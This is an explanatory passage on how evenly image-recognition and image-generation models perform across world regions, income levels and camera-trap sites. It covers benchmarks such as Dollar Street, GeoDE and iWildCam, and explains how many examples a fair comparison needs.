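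Better results on the marked pictures did not make the model's performance more even across regions. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, from an overlapping team, includes a similar comparison on Dollar Street. The gap between Europe and Africa grew from 15.2 to 16.2 points with the texture-resistant model. Three of the four other training methods narrowed the gap, but none by more than two points. Reducing reliance on texture seems to fix some errors on pictures from poor homes and at least as many on pictures from rich ones.

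### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Newer models recognise more of the objects in poor homes than older ones did, but whether the accuracy gap between rich and poor homes has narrowed depends on how it is measured. A hypothetical model that is right on 60% of pictures from poor homes and 87% of pictures from rich ones has a gap of 27 points, and its error rate is about three times as high in poor homes. If a later model scores 80% and 93.5%, the gap has halved to 13.5 points, but the error rate is still about three times as high in poor homes.

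*DINOv3* (2025) provides the clearest comparison over time. In it, Meta researchers tested three generations of the company's image models in the same way. These models learn from pictures without labels or captions. The test follows the household-based method of *Fairness Indicators*, whose formula puts the boundaries between low, medium and high incomes near $90 and $1,800 a month. According to *DINOv2* (2023), which describes the second generation, the test covers 16,073 pictures from 289 homes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published scores.

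| Model | Low-income accuracy (%) | High-income accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Low-income errors ÷ high-income errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 (2022) | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 3.0 |
| DINOv2 (2023) | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 3.4 |
| DINOv3 (2025) | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 3.3 |

The accuracy gap between rich and poor homes narrowed by 5.6 points between 2022 and 2025, mainly because accuracy in poor homes rose by almost 10 points. But the error rate fell by about a quarter in poor homes and about a third in rich ones, so poor homes' error rate rose slightly relative to that of rich homes. Comparing such figures across papers requires checking how they were calculated. *DINOv2* gives its model's income gap as 31.7% in the text, which matches neither the 23.1 points in the table nor the relative drop in accuracy from rich to poor homes, which is 25.5%.

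Vision-language models, which take images and text and either answer in text or match the two, have made less progress. *SigLIP 2* (2025) presents a Google model that matches images with text. Developers often use such models to process images in AI assistants. SigLIP 2 was trained on captions in many languages, a change that had narrowed the income gap in experiments by Pouget and colleagues.

The Google researchers sorted about 21,000 Dollar Street pictures into 96 classes and measured the largest gap in accuracy between income groups. In the eight combinations of model size and resolution where they tested both the old and the new SigLIP, the gap was 29.2 to 32.0 points with the old version and 28.1 to 31.1 with the new. The new version narrowed the gap in all eight, but by at most 1.6 points, and the researchers described the benefits as very minor or absent. Overall accuracy on Dollar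 Street rose by about three points for a mid-sized version while the gap barely changed, so poor and rich homes gained nearly equally. Equal gains reduce the richer group's error rate by a larger proportion, so the relative gap in error rates is unlikely to have narrowed.

Training on far more data made little difference to the income gap on Dollar Street. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion picture-text pairs from the web. Every model went through 100 billion examples in total, so the smaller datasets were repeated. With the smallest model, the gap fell from 32.5 points with 1 billion pairs to 29.0 with 100 billion. It rose from 29.7 to 30.4 with the medium model and hardly changed with the largest, from 32.2 to 32.1. The researchers concluded that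 more data reduced disparities, but on Dollar Street only the smallest model's results support this.

The larger dataset did help the models work out where a picture came from. Wang and colleagues showed the medium model ten examples of each answer, then tested it on guessing the origin of Dollar Street pictures. Its accuracy was 35.9% after training on 10 billion pairs and 41.7% after training on 100 billion. The new SigLIP also improved much more at this than at naming objects. A model can evidently learn what a Nigerian kitchen looks like without learning to name the things in it as reliably as those in a Swedish kitchen.

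The gaps in these tests are about 30 points, compared with 10 points in 2019, but the 2019 test was too different to show whether recognition in poor homes has become worse. In 2019, a system could give five answers in its own words, and a person decided whether any of them fitted. In the SigLIP tests, the model has to choose the right class from a fixed list. The income groups and pictures also differ. Only results from the same test, such as the three in the table, can show a trend.

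Richards and colleagues tested 98 models in *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* and found that the gap between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that recognises almost nothing anywhere has almost no gap. As models improve, they recognise the easier pictures from rich homes first, and the gap widens. It can shrink again once accuracy in rich homes approaches 100% and has little room to rise. This may be why the gap narrowed for Meta's models, whose accuracy in rich homes was over 90%.

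In *STAMP*'s September 2026 results, better models gained more points in richer homes, which fits the earlier part of this pattern. *STAMP* used only 1,600 Dollar Street pictures, from homes with incomes of $210 to $1,841 a month. That range left out the poorest and richest homes, so the test probably understates how unevenly the gains are spread.

Training on Dollar Street itself reduced the gap between regions by the most percentage points. Richards and colleagues took a model trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, which assigns the labels, on some of the Dollar Street pictures. On the remaining pictures, average accuracy rose from 23.5% to 76.8%, and the accuracy gap between Europe and Africa fell from 17.1 points to 5.5. The relative gap in error rates probably barely changed. If the average lay midway between the two regions, Africa's error rate was about 1.25 times Europe's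 before the retraining and about 1.27 times afterwards.

Some of the gain in accuracy may not carry over to other homes. The dataset has fewer than 300 homes, so a random split would put photos of the same house in both the training and test sets, and the model could learn the house along with the object. Retraining also teaches the model Dollar Street's labels, so it is marked correct for calling a clay pot a refrigerator. However, the researchers found a smaller gap on GeoDE, a separate worldwide collection, which suggests that the model also learned something more general.

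## GeoDE and other tests built to cover the world

Dollar Street shows fewer than 300 homes, and its labels sometimes name what an object is for instead of what it is. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *GeoDE*, paying people in six regions to photograph particular objects around them. They collected 61,940 pictures in 40 classes, from toothbrushes and stoves to buses and religious buildings.

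### How residents took the pictures

The researchers hired more than 4,500 workers through Appen, a company that recruits people for small paid tasks. Each request was for up to three new photos of different objects of one type, such as three different bags. The object had to be well lit and in full view, and had to fill at least a quarter of the picture. Appen's staff checked every photo. The pictures cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total, not counting the researchers' time.

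Most of the pictures in each region come from three or four countries where Appen already had workers:

- **Africa:** Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa
- **East Asia:** China, Japan and South Korea
- **Southeast Asia:** Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand
- **West Asia:** Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates
- **Americas:** Argentina, Colombia and Mexico
- **Europe:** Italy, Romania, Spain and Britain

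None of the six regions takes in South Asia, the United States or Canada.

Photos downloaded from the web show what someone thought was worth posting, and few people post their dustbin. Commissioning photographs removes this selection effect because researchers can ask for a picture of a dustbin. Ramaswamy and colleagues noticed, for example, that the stoves in their commissioned pictures looked more used than the ones in ImageNet.

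Other selection effects remain. Every contributor worked for Appen and had a phone with a decent camera, which probably leaves out the poorest homes. The rules on lighting and framing also exclude dim or partly blocked views, which Gustafson and colleagues had linked to recognition errors in low-income homes. The wording of requests also affected what was collected, as asking for a "stove" brought in too few pictures until the researchers defined it as any cooking surface.

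GeoDE may exaggerate how much everyday objects in general vary between regions, because the researchers looked for objects likely to differ in appearance around the world. They did this partly by checking how well a simple model could guess the region from pictures with a given tag.

### Accuracy in Africa, East Asia and Southeast Asia

Ramaswamy and colleagues used GeoDE to test CLIP and a classifier they had trained on ImageNet pictures of the same objects. Both did best on pictures from Europe and worst on pictures from Africa, and East Asia was only about a percentage point ahead of Africa. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each system identified correctly. The last row is for a classifier trained on a mix of ImageNet and GeoDE pictures.

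| System | Africa | East Asia | Southeast Asia | West Asia | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| Trained on ImageNet and GeoDE | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 |

Gaps for individual types of object were much larger. CLIP recognised more than 88% of European fences, but only 60% of African fences and 59% of Southeast Asian ones. It recognised 95% of stoves from the Americas and 67% of those from East Asia, where some stoves have only one or two burners. It also tended to label houses in Asia as religious buildings.

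To check whether such gaps could be due to chance, the researchers divided the pictures into six random groups 500 times and recorded how much accuracy varied. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range that covered 95% of the random results. With six regions per object, chance alone would produce this result for about ten objects, so most of the 31 probably reflect real differences. With a much stricter threshold, 21 objects still had at least one region outside the range.

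### Adding the pictures to training

For the last row of the table, the researchers kept the training set at 38,353 pictures but replaced most of the ImageNet pictures with 29,820 from GeoDE. Average accuracy on GeoDE pictures not used in training rose from 66.9% to 87.8%. The accuracy gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3, but the ratio of Africa's error rate to Europe's rose slightly, from 1.24 to 1.33.

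Europe's score rose by 20 points, almost as much as Africa's 24. ImageNet already has plenty of European pictures, so much of the gain probably came from learning the style of GeoDE's photos. The researchers checked this by adding one region's pictures at a time. Each addition improved accuracy in Europe too, but more in the region the pictures came from, so some of the benefit was regional.

A test on Dollar Street, which has a different style, better shows what carries over to other images. On the 13 classes the two datasets share, average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%. Accuracy on light fixtures rose from 36% to 63%, but fell from 76% to 68% on dustbins and from 89% to 85% on stoves. The plain average of the 13 class scores rose a little less, from 67% to 74%, so the published average presumably gives more weight to classes with more pictures.

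### Two worldwide tests with different answers

GeoDE and Dollar Street give very different results for how evenly a model works around the world. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* reports the gap between the best and worst regions for the same models on both datasets. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. DINOv2 had the smallest GeoDE gap of the 98 models, at 2.5 points, but a large one on Dollar Street.

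Overall accuracy differs even more. The largest model in *SigLIP 2* identified 95.7% of GeoDE's pictures correctly and 57.2% of Dollar Street's. A test on which a model scores above 95% has little room left to reveal regional gaps. *DataComp* (2023), a project for comparing training datasets, also reports smaller gaps on GeoDE than on Dollar Street. It found no regional bias on GeoDE even in classifiers trained on ImageNet, although Ramaswamy and colleagues had measured one on the same pictures. It warns that its own models might have geographic biases that GeoDE does not reveal.

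Dollar Street and GeoDE differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Dollar Street has more classes, less reliable labels and many pictures from very poor homes. GeoDE has clear pictures of single objects, mostly from countries with large numbers of online workers. A small gap on GeoDE is good evidence that a model can recognise a clearly photographed Nigerian stove, but weaker evidence that it can recognise objects in a dark kitchen in Burkina Faso.

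The choice can even reverse a conclusion. Hall, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *DIG In*, studied five image generators, which make pictures from a written description, or prompt. They compared the generated pictures with real ones from each region, using software that turns every picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures have similar numbers. Each real picture gets a sphere around it that reaches as far as one of its nearest real neighbours. The researchers then calculated two scores:

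precision = generated pictures inside at least one sphere / all generated pictures

coverage = real pictures whose sphere contains a generated picture / all real pictures

Precision measures realism and coverage measures variety. A generator that makes realistic images of only one kind of car has high precision and low coverage.

The researchers first gave each generator only the name of an object, then added the region, as in "car in Africa". With GeoDE as the source of real pictures, naming the region lowered both scores for four of the five generators. The pictures for Africa, East Asia and West Asia were generally less realistic and less varied than those for Europe and the Americas. The generated African cars were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert scenes, which are rare in GeoDE. Naming a country usually produced more variety than naming a region.

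Most of these patterns held when Dollar Street supplied the real pictures, but naming the region in the prompt appeared to help for Africa. Hall and colleagues think this is because Dollar Street focuses on poorer, less photographed places and sets no minimum size for the object, so its pictures show more of the surroundings. These pictures probably look more like the generators' stereotypes. On this explanation, the generators showed a poor, rural Africa when the prompt named it, which matched Dollar Street more closely than GeoDE but was no better as a portrayal of Africa.

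The explanation is plausible, though a direct test would compare the generated pictures separately with Dollar Street's richer and poorer African homes. The results are also uncertain because the software that measured similarity was trained on ImageNet, so it may be better at telling Western scenes apart than African ones.

### Measuring image generators without reference photographs

*GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoided having to choose reference pictures by using a vision-language model to describe the generated ones. It tested three versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev, all openly available. For each of 16 countries, each generator made 250 pictures of each of ten things, such as houses, cars and plates of food, for a total of 160,000 pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated, from 1 to 5, how wealthy each scene looked and how well kept the object was. It also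 answered multiple-choice questions about details such as the type of roof or road.

The researchers turned the spread of answers to each question into a diversity score:

diversity = (exp(H) − 1) / (k − 1), where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here k is the number of possible answers and pᵢ is the share of pictures with answer i. The score is 0 if every picture has the same answer and 1 if all the answers are equally common. If half the houses are brick, half are stone and the list includes three other materials that no house uses, the score is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.25.

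Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia had an average wealth rating of 2.31, compared with 3.53 for Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. These countries differ in income, so the gap does not by itself show an error. The lack of variety among pictures of the same country is better evidence of distortion. About 77% of the cars in pictures of Nigeria were on dirt or gravel roads, while 85% of the cars in pictures of the United States were on paved roads. One version of Stable Diffusion made 99% of Egyptian houses out of stone.

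FLUX.1-dev made almost every country look prosperous. Its pictures averaged 3.82 for wealth and 4.73 for upkeep, with a diversity score of only 0.15 for upkeep. It mostly avoided the stereotype of poverty, but hardly ever showed anything worn.

To compare the generated pictures with real ones, the researchers scored GeoDE's photographs in the same way. GeoDE scored 0.60 for variety in objects and 0.42 for variety in backgrounds, while the generated pictures scored 0.44 and 0.31. The difference was largest for upkeep and small for wealth. But GeoDE's regions don't include India or the United States, so this comparison provides little evidence about two of the countries where the contrast was strongest.

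Gemini's ratings are also less certain for some countries than others. On 240 test questions about objects and backgrounds, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 86% of the time. For wealth and upkeep, people rated pictures of their own country, and Gemini's ratings had rank correlations with theirs of 0.76 for wealth and 0.69 for upkeep. The researchers could not find enough participants in Nigeria and Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria checked the ratings for that country, which was one of the three that came out poorest.

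### How many examples a regional comparison needs

In January 2026, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, reported a much more even result. They had Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, make a four-second video of each of 500 tourist attractions. People then compared frames from the videos with a real photograph and scored the match from 0 to 5. Liu and Zhang concluded that the model's visual knowledge was relatively uniform across continents. These are the scores they published:

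| Continent | Average score | Standard deviation | Attractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3.02 | 0.86 | 249 |
| Americas | 3.62 | 0.77 | 67 |
| Asia | 2.93 | 0.91 | 52 |
| Africa | 3.00 | 0.71 | 8 |
| Oceania | 3.60 | 0.42 | 5 |

Africa and Europe have almost the same average, but Africa's is based on eight attractions. Its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between samples, is 0.71/√8, or 0.25. With so few attractions, the 95% interval extends about 2.4 standard errors either way, from roughly 2.4 to 3.6. Europe's runs from 2.9 to 3.1. The true African average could be half a point above or below Europe's, and the study would probably not have detected the difference.

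Liu and Zhang used a statistical test that treats two continents as equivalent if the difference between them is reliably less than one point. They published results for the three pairs among the Americas, Asia and Europe, but none for pairs that included Africa or Oceania. One point is a generous limit when all five averages are within 0.7 of each other. The Americas scored 0.69 higher than Asia, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.99, and the two still counted as equivalent, though they would not have with a limit of half a point.

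The prompts may also have hidden some gaps. For the main experiment, a language model wrote several sentences describing the scene in a real photograph of each attraction, so Sora 2 could follow the description without knowing the place. With one-sentence prompts for 50 attractions, the average score from an automated judge fell from 3.78 to 3.49, but the researchers did not publish this comparison by region. They also suggested that Sora 2 might be mediocre everywhere, in which case regional gaps could appear as video generators improve.

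For tests where each answer is right or wrong, a standard formula gives the number of examples needed to compare two regions:

n per region ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in the two regions, written as fractions. The formula assumes a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the given size (the power). The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

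A test needs 196 examples from each region to distinguish 90% accuracy from 80%, and about 900 to distinguish 85% from 80%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number needed, so small regional samples can detect only very large failures.

GeoDE has about 10,000 pictures per region, far more than the 450 or so needed to detect CLIP's seven-point gap between Europe and Africa. For a single object, it usually has 200 to 350 pictures per region, enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a five-point one. The fence gap was so large that about 35 pictures per region would have been enough. At the accuracy of the newest models, telling 95% from 94% takes about 8,100 pictures per region, so even the full dataset is only just big enough.

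The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. GeoDE's workers contributed up to 14 pictures each on average, so the real requirements are higher than the formula gives, as with the homes in Dollar Street.

Small regional samples can exaggerate gaps as well as hide them. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well vision-language models could work out where a picture was taken, and reported scores up to 42.7% higher in some areas than in others. The test has 810 pictures, 500 of which test whether models can identify the country. If those 500 were divided evenly among six regions, each would have about 83, enough to detect a gap of about 22 points when accuracy is around 50%. When many gaps are compared, chance also tends to inflate the largest one.

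Test designers can reduce geographic skew through stratified sampling, which means deciding in advance how many examples to take from each kind of place. *GeoAgent* (2026) does this with Google Street View scenes because earlier tests of the same skill leaned towards Europe and North America. It still can't include places that Google's cameras haven't visited.

### A few Indian states standing in for the country

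GeoDE's African images come mostly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, and a dataset can similarly represent a whole country with images from a few places. *IndicFairFace* (Mohsin, Khan and colleagues, 2026) has faces of 100 men and 100 women from each of India's 28 states and eight union territories, 7,200 pictures in all. A second version adds recoloured copies to reach 14,400.

The researchers found most faces through Wikidata, a public database that records where people were born, and took the pictures from Wikimedia Commons. For places with too few pictures, such as Mizoram and Ladakh, they added results from web searches like "Mizoram man face". Where they still had too few, they added altered copies, such as mirror images. Some of the smaller states therefore have fewer than 200 different pictures, and the web searches may have skewed some of those toward faces seen as typical.

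They then used CLIP and similar models to rank the faces by how well they matched phrases such as "Indian person", and looked at the top 500. With no regional preference, the top 500 would include about 14 faces from each state or territory, or about 70 from any five. For most of the models, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and Gujarat together supplied 220 to 250. Nagaland, Mizoram, Sikkim and other north-eastern states usually supplied one to three each, and sometimes none.

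A second experiment imitated a recruitment tool that labelled each face as an "Indian candidate" or a "foreign candidate". It covered 11 states and territories whose faces had matched "Indian" poorly in the first test. One version of OpenAI's CLIP labelled 87% of the faces from Assam as Indian, but only 24% of those from Mizoram and Nagaland and 22% of those from Arunachal Pradesh. A company that screened applicants with such a tool could wrongly treat most people from the last three states as foreigners.

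Mohsin and colleagues tried to fix this by finding the features that best distinguished faces from different states and removing them from the models' internal representations. This made the top 500 much more even and barely affected the models' accuracy on standard image tests. In the recruitment experiment, the same version of CLIP then labelled every face as Indian. But the published scores cover only Indian faces, so a model that called everyone Indian would also score 100%. Testing the model on faces from neighbouring countries such as Myanmar and Nepal would show whether it can still tell the difference, or whether a face is any basis for deciding someone's nationality.

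## Wildlife recognition at camera sites the model has not seen

Ecologists fix camera traps in one place in the wild to see which animals live there. Heat or movement triggers the camera, which usually takes a short burst of photos. No photographer chooses the moment or the angle, so the pictures avoid many of the selection effects of web photos. But each camera photographs the same patch of ground repeatedly, so a model can learn to recognize the background instead of the animals.

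Suppose a camera by a stream photographs mostly raccoons and one on a dry slope photographs mostly coyotes. A model trained on both can score well by labelling any photo of the stream "raccoon". This shortcut works on new photos from the same camera but fails when an ecologist sets up a camera at a new site, which can be only a few hundred metres away.

### Familiar and held-out cameras

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the effect with 57,868 photos from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. The photos showed 15 classes of animal, such as coyotes and birds, or nothing at all. The researchers trained a classifier on photos from ten of the cameras. They then tested it on photos that the same ten cameras had taken on other days, and on photos from nine held-out locations. These are the error rates without the empty photos:

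| What the classifier received | Familiar cameras | Held-out cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Only the part showing the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Errors more than doubled in both rows. All the cameras were in one region and the overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so unfamiliar animals cannot explain much of the increase. Cropping out the background roughly halved the errors at both familiar and held-out cameras, but the held-out cameras still had more than twice as many. The classifier probably learned more than the scenery at its ten training cameras, since lighting, viewing angle and camera type also differ between sites.

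More photos from the same cameras hardly improved recognition at new locations. The classifier correctly named 80.6% of the cropped animals at held-out locations when trained on a quarter of the photos, and 83.4% when trained on all of them. The researchers estimated that a classifier needs about 500 training examples of a species to reach a given error rate at familiar cameras, and about 10,000 to reach the same rate at new ones. The estimate is rough, because the trend lines behind it explain only about a quarter of the variation.

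The ability to find an animal carried over to new cameras much better than the ability to name it. A detector that draws boxes around animals scored about 77 out of 100 at cameras used in training and 71 at new ones. When the researchers took its most confident answer from each burst of photos, it scored about 85 at both.

Many wildlife researchers set aside a random sample of their photos for testing. This puts photos from every camera in both the training and test sets, and can even separate two frames of the same burst, taken a second apart. The score then shows how well the model does at cameras it was trained on. Beery and colleagues took training and test photos from different days and kept each burst together, so an ordinary random split would probably have given an error rate below their 19.1%. The 41.0% error rate at new cameras is the relevant one for a project that plans to move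 its cameras.

Random splits are still common. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026) reviews 201 journal articles from 2020 to 2026 on AI for camera traps. In 30% of them, the only test was a random split of the same material, and another 8% gave no performance figures beyond the training data. The remaining 62% included a harder test, and that share did not rise over the period. One insect detector in the review scored 96.1 out of 100 on its original test set and 25.8 on photos from new field traps. The team that retested it attributed the drop to different insects, plants growing into view, and their own removal of near-duplicate photos that the training and test sets had shared.

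Some developers have changed their practice. Magaldi (2026), in *DeepForestVisionV2*, divided 1.5 million photos from African tropical forests by camera, so no camera supplied both training and validation photos. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a model for British mammals, warns that its test results do not show how well the model would perform at a new site.

### iWildCam

Koh and colleagues included a larger test of the same kind, iWildCam, in their benchmarks for distribution shift. Their version has 203,029 photos from 323 cameras, sorted into 182 classes, one of which is "empty". They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others, which they chose at random. The photos come from a Wildlife Conservation Society collection, which covers 414 locations in 12 countries according to *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021).

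They scored the models by macro F1. For a species such as the impala, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "impala" labels that are right, with recall, the share of impala photos that it labels "impala":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. The standard model scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at held-out ones. Its accuracy fell much less, from 75.7% to 71.6%. About a third of the photos are empty and a few common species fill much of the rest, so accuracy mostly reflects the easy cases. A project that tracks an endangered animal could wrongly conclude from the four-point drop that the model works nearly as well at new sites.

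The size of the loss depends on which cameras the researchers hold out. The same model scored 37.4 on a separate group of 32 unseen cameras, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training. Different groups of cameras include different species, which affects the macro F1. Koh and colleagues expected the gap to survive a stricter comparison on the same photos, but they did not run one. They also gave no scores by country, so the test shows how the model does at new cameras but not whether it does worse in some countries.

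Koh and colleagues tried three published methods for coping with unfamiliar places:

- **CORAL** trains the model so that its internal features have similar statistics at every camera.
- **IRM** (invariant risk minimisation) favours features for which the same final classifier works best at every camera.
- **Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimisation) concentrates training on the camera with the worst results.

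At held-out cameras, CORAL scored 32.8, the standard model 31.0, Group DRO 23.9 and IRM 15.1. CORAL's lead over the standard model is too small to count as an improvement, given how much the standard model's score varied between training runs. IRM may have done badly because its penalty is hard to estimate for cameras with few photos.

Bigger models have helped more. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) lists the best results on the same test as of that year. Its method, FLYP, adapts CLIP to the wildlife photos by training it the same way it was originally trained. The first row below is the standard model from 2020.

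| System | Familiar cameras | Held-out cameras | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Standard training, PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Standard training, large vision transformer | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| FLYP, large vision transformer | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |

The held-out score rose by 15 points, almost to the first model's score at familiar cameras. But the familiar score rose by nearly 13 points, so the gap barely narrowed. *AutoFT* (2024) later beat FLYP's held-out score with another way of adapting CLIP.

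### Which animals and places have the most data

A model also has trouble at a new site if it has seen few pictures of the animals there. One common source of pictures is iNaturalist, a website and app where the public uploads photos of wildlife. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) reports that iNaturalist's 2017 training set, which has 579,184 pictures, is 37% birds, 27% plants, 17% insects and 5% mammals. Scientists have named about a million species of insect but only about 11,000 of bird, so the typical insect species has far fewer pictures than the typical bird species, or none.

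iNaturalist also passes records to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), an international database that pools sightings with museum specimens and survey data. GBIF's records lean heavily towards birds and towards North America and Europe.

Alsini describes a test of an insect classifier trained on 1.12 million GBIF pictures and then used, without further training, on light-trap photos from Costa Rica and Ecuador. It recognised 97.0% of the insects at the level of order, such as beetles or moths, but only 58.5% at the level of species. Overall, 29.2% of its species labels were correct. Geography was only part of the problem, because about a fifth of the insects were too small in the photos to identify reliably.

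The research is similarly skewed. Of the 201 articles in Alsini's review, 75 used photos from Europe, 50 from Africa, 41 from North America, 35 from Asia, 23 from Australia and Oceania, and 10 from Latin America. Of the 50 that used African photos, 23 relied on Snapshot Serengeti, a large collection from a single Tanzanian savanna, or on datasets derived from it. Alsini searched only English-language journals in one database, so the review probably leaves out some Latin American work.

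Reptiles and amphibians appear in just 5% of the articles, partly because most camera traps respond to differences in surface temperature, so a frog or lizard can walk past without triggering one. Relabelling or resampling the images cannot add animals that were never photographed.

### Finding an animal and naming it

In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using a general detector to find the animal and a second model, trained on a smaller set of local photos, to identify its species. Their detector became MegaDetector, which marks animals, people and vehicles without identifying species. About a quarter of the articles in Alsini's review used it.

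SpeciesNet combines MegaDetector with a worldwide classifier trained on more than 65 million images. The classifier can assign more than 2,000 labels. It uses the country where the photo was taken to rule out unlikely labels, and gives a broader label, such as an animal family, when its confidence is low.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, November 2026) compared SpeciesNet with three regional models on 31,131 photos from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. None of the photos came from the regional models' training data. Like SpeciesNet, the regional model DeepFaune-SSA uses MegaDetector to find animals, then names them with a classifier trained on 52,292 images of 33 kinds of African animal. The other two regional models find and name animals in a single step.

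| Model | Animal found | Species named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 98.4% | 90.1% |
| SpeciesNet | 97.7% | 53.0% |
| YOLOv10x, single step | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| YOLO26x, single step | 75.5% | 54.7% |

SpeciesNet found nearly every animal but named a species in only 57% of the photos. When it did, it was right 93.6% of the time. For another 31.7% of the photos, it gave a correct but broader label of little use to a ranger, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. It did worst in Malawi's woodland, where it named 34.2% of the animals correctly. The single-step models were trained on the same regional photos as DeepFaune-SSA but missed about a quarter of the animals, which supports detecting animals and identifying them in separate steps.

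The comparison favours DeepFaune-SSA in some ways. Fergus used only photos of animals that match its 33 classes, or close relatives of them, while SpeciesNet had to choose from a far longer list. The test also left out empty photos, so it does not measure how often each model would report an animal when there is none. Even so, DeepFaune-SSA's score of 90.1% in three countries that contributed no training photos is a strong result, and the score varied by less than two points between desert, savanna and woodland.

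Missed detections already have consequences at one of the Kenyan sites that use Fergus's software. Since September 2026, the site has used three cameras to detect elephants, and an alert opens a valve on the water supply to a well that people living nearby also use. The site runs the single-step YOLO26x model, and if the model misses an elephant, the valve stays shut.

### Where models transfer well

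Alsini's review describes several cases where a model worked at sites it had not seen, and most of the best results came from MegaDetector. In one study, researchers moved a smart camera from a temperate forest to semi-arid heathland. The accuracy of the camera's own detector, trained only at the forest site, fell from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. At the same heathland sites, MegaDetector found 98% of the animals, and 99% of its detections were correct.

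Models that identify species also transfer better when their training photos come from many places. *From pixels to conservation*, another review, reports that models trained on the Serengeti are 60–70% accurate in other African ecosystems, compared with 96.6% for one such model on Serengeti photos. Alsini describes a European classifier, trained on photos from many partners, that scored 97.3% in validation and 93.6% on 213,059 photos from unseen sites. This classifier, too, did worse on rare species, and fewer than half of the animals it labelled as ibex were ibex.

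Recognizing animals on another continent is much harder. In *WildIng* (2026), a vision-language model's accuracy fell from 84.8% on photos from the Serengeti to 16.2% on photos from the American cameras in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Few of the animals live in both places, so the drop combines the effects of unfamiliar scenery and unfamiliar species. Adding written descriptions of the images to the model's input brought accuracy back up to between 40% and 50%.

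At a new site, training on similar animals may matter more than training on similar scenery. On videos of deer and pigs from Guam, a tropical Pacific island, a classifier trained in a temperate region was right 78–84% of the time. Its training data included roe deer and wild boar, which look similar to the animals in the Guam videos. A classifier trained in tropical Africa, where the scenery is more like Guam's, was right 39–67% of the time.

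A few hundred local photos per species can recover much of the performance lost at new sites. In the Australian Wet Tropics, researchers adapted SpeciesNet to 15 local species and tested it in areas whose cameras had supplied no training photos. The adapted model had a macro F1 of 0.909, compared with 0.964 at cameras that had supplied training photos. A model they trained from scratch on the same species scored 0.839.

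Even where cameras stay in place, a recognition model needs retraining on newer photos from time to time. At watering points in Texas, a model trained on images from 2017 correctly recognised 96% of that year's photos without animals, but only 77.7% of those taken two years later. Retraining on newer images corrected this.

### What the errors do to a survey

Ecologists rarely need every photo labeled correctly. Many surveys estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives, and a handful of correct photos can be enough to record a species at a site. Missed photos therefore matter less than one would expect from the error rates. False labels can matter more because they can record a species at sites where it does not live.

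A large comparison in Alsini's review found that occupancy estimates can change little when AI labels replace experts' labels. Researchers ran MegaDetector and SpeciesNet on about 3.8 million photos from 1,227 cameras in three regions, with no human checks, and compared the results with experts' labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the occupancy estimates differed by 0.03 to 0.07 on average. The two sets of labels also led to the same conclusion 83–94% of the time about whether an environmental feature made a species more or less common. Most of the disagreement involved rare species and species that look alike.

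Another study, of three desert species in 388,108 photos, had a very different outcome. It used older models that classified 82.1% to 95.6% of images correctly. But their false-positive rates ranged from 10.2% to 87.9%, and the resulting occupancy estimates were between 33% too low and 166% too high. With the largest overestimate, a species that lives at 30% of sites would seem to live at 80%. When the researchers used the models only to discard empty photos and had people label the rest, the results matched those of two people checking every photo, with 97.7% less work.

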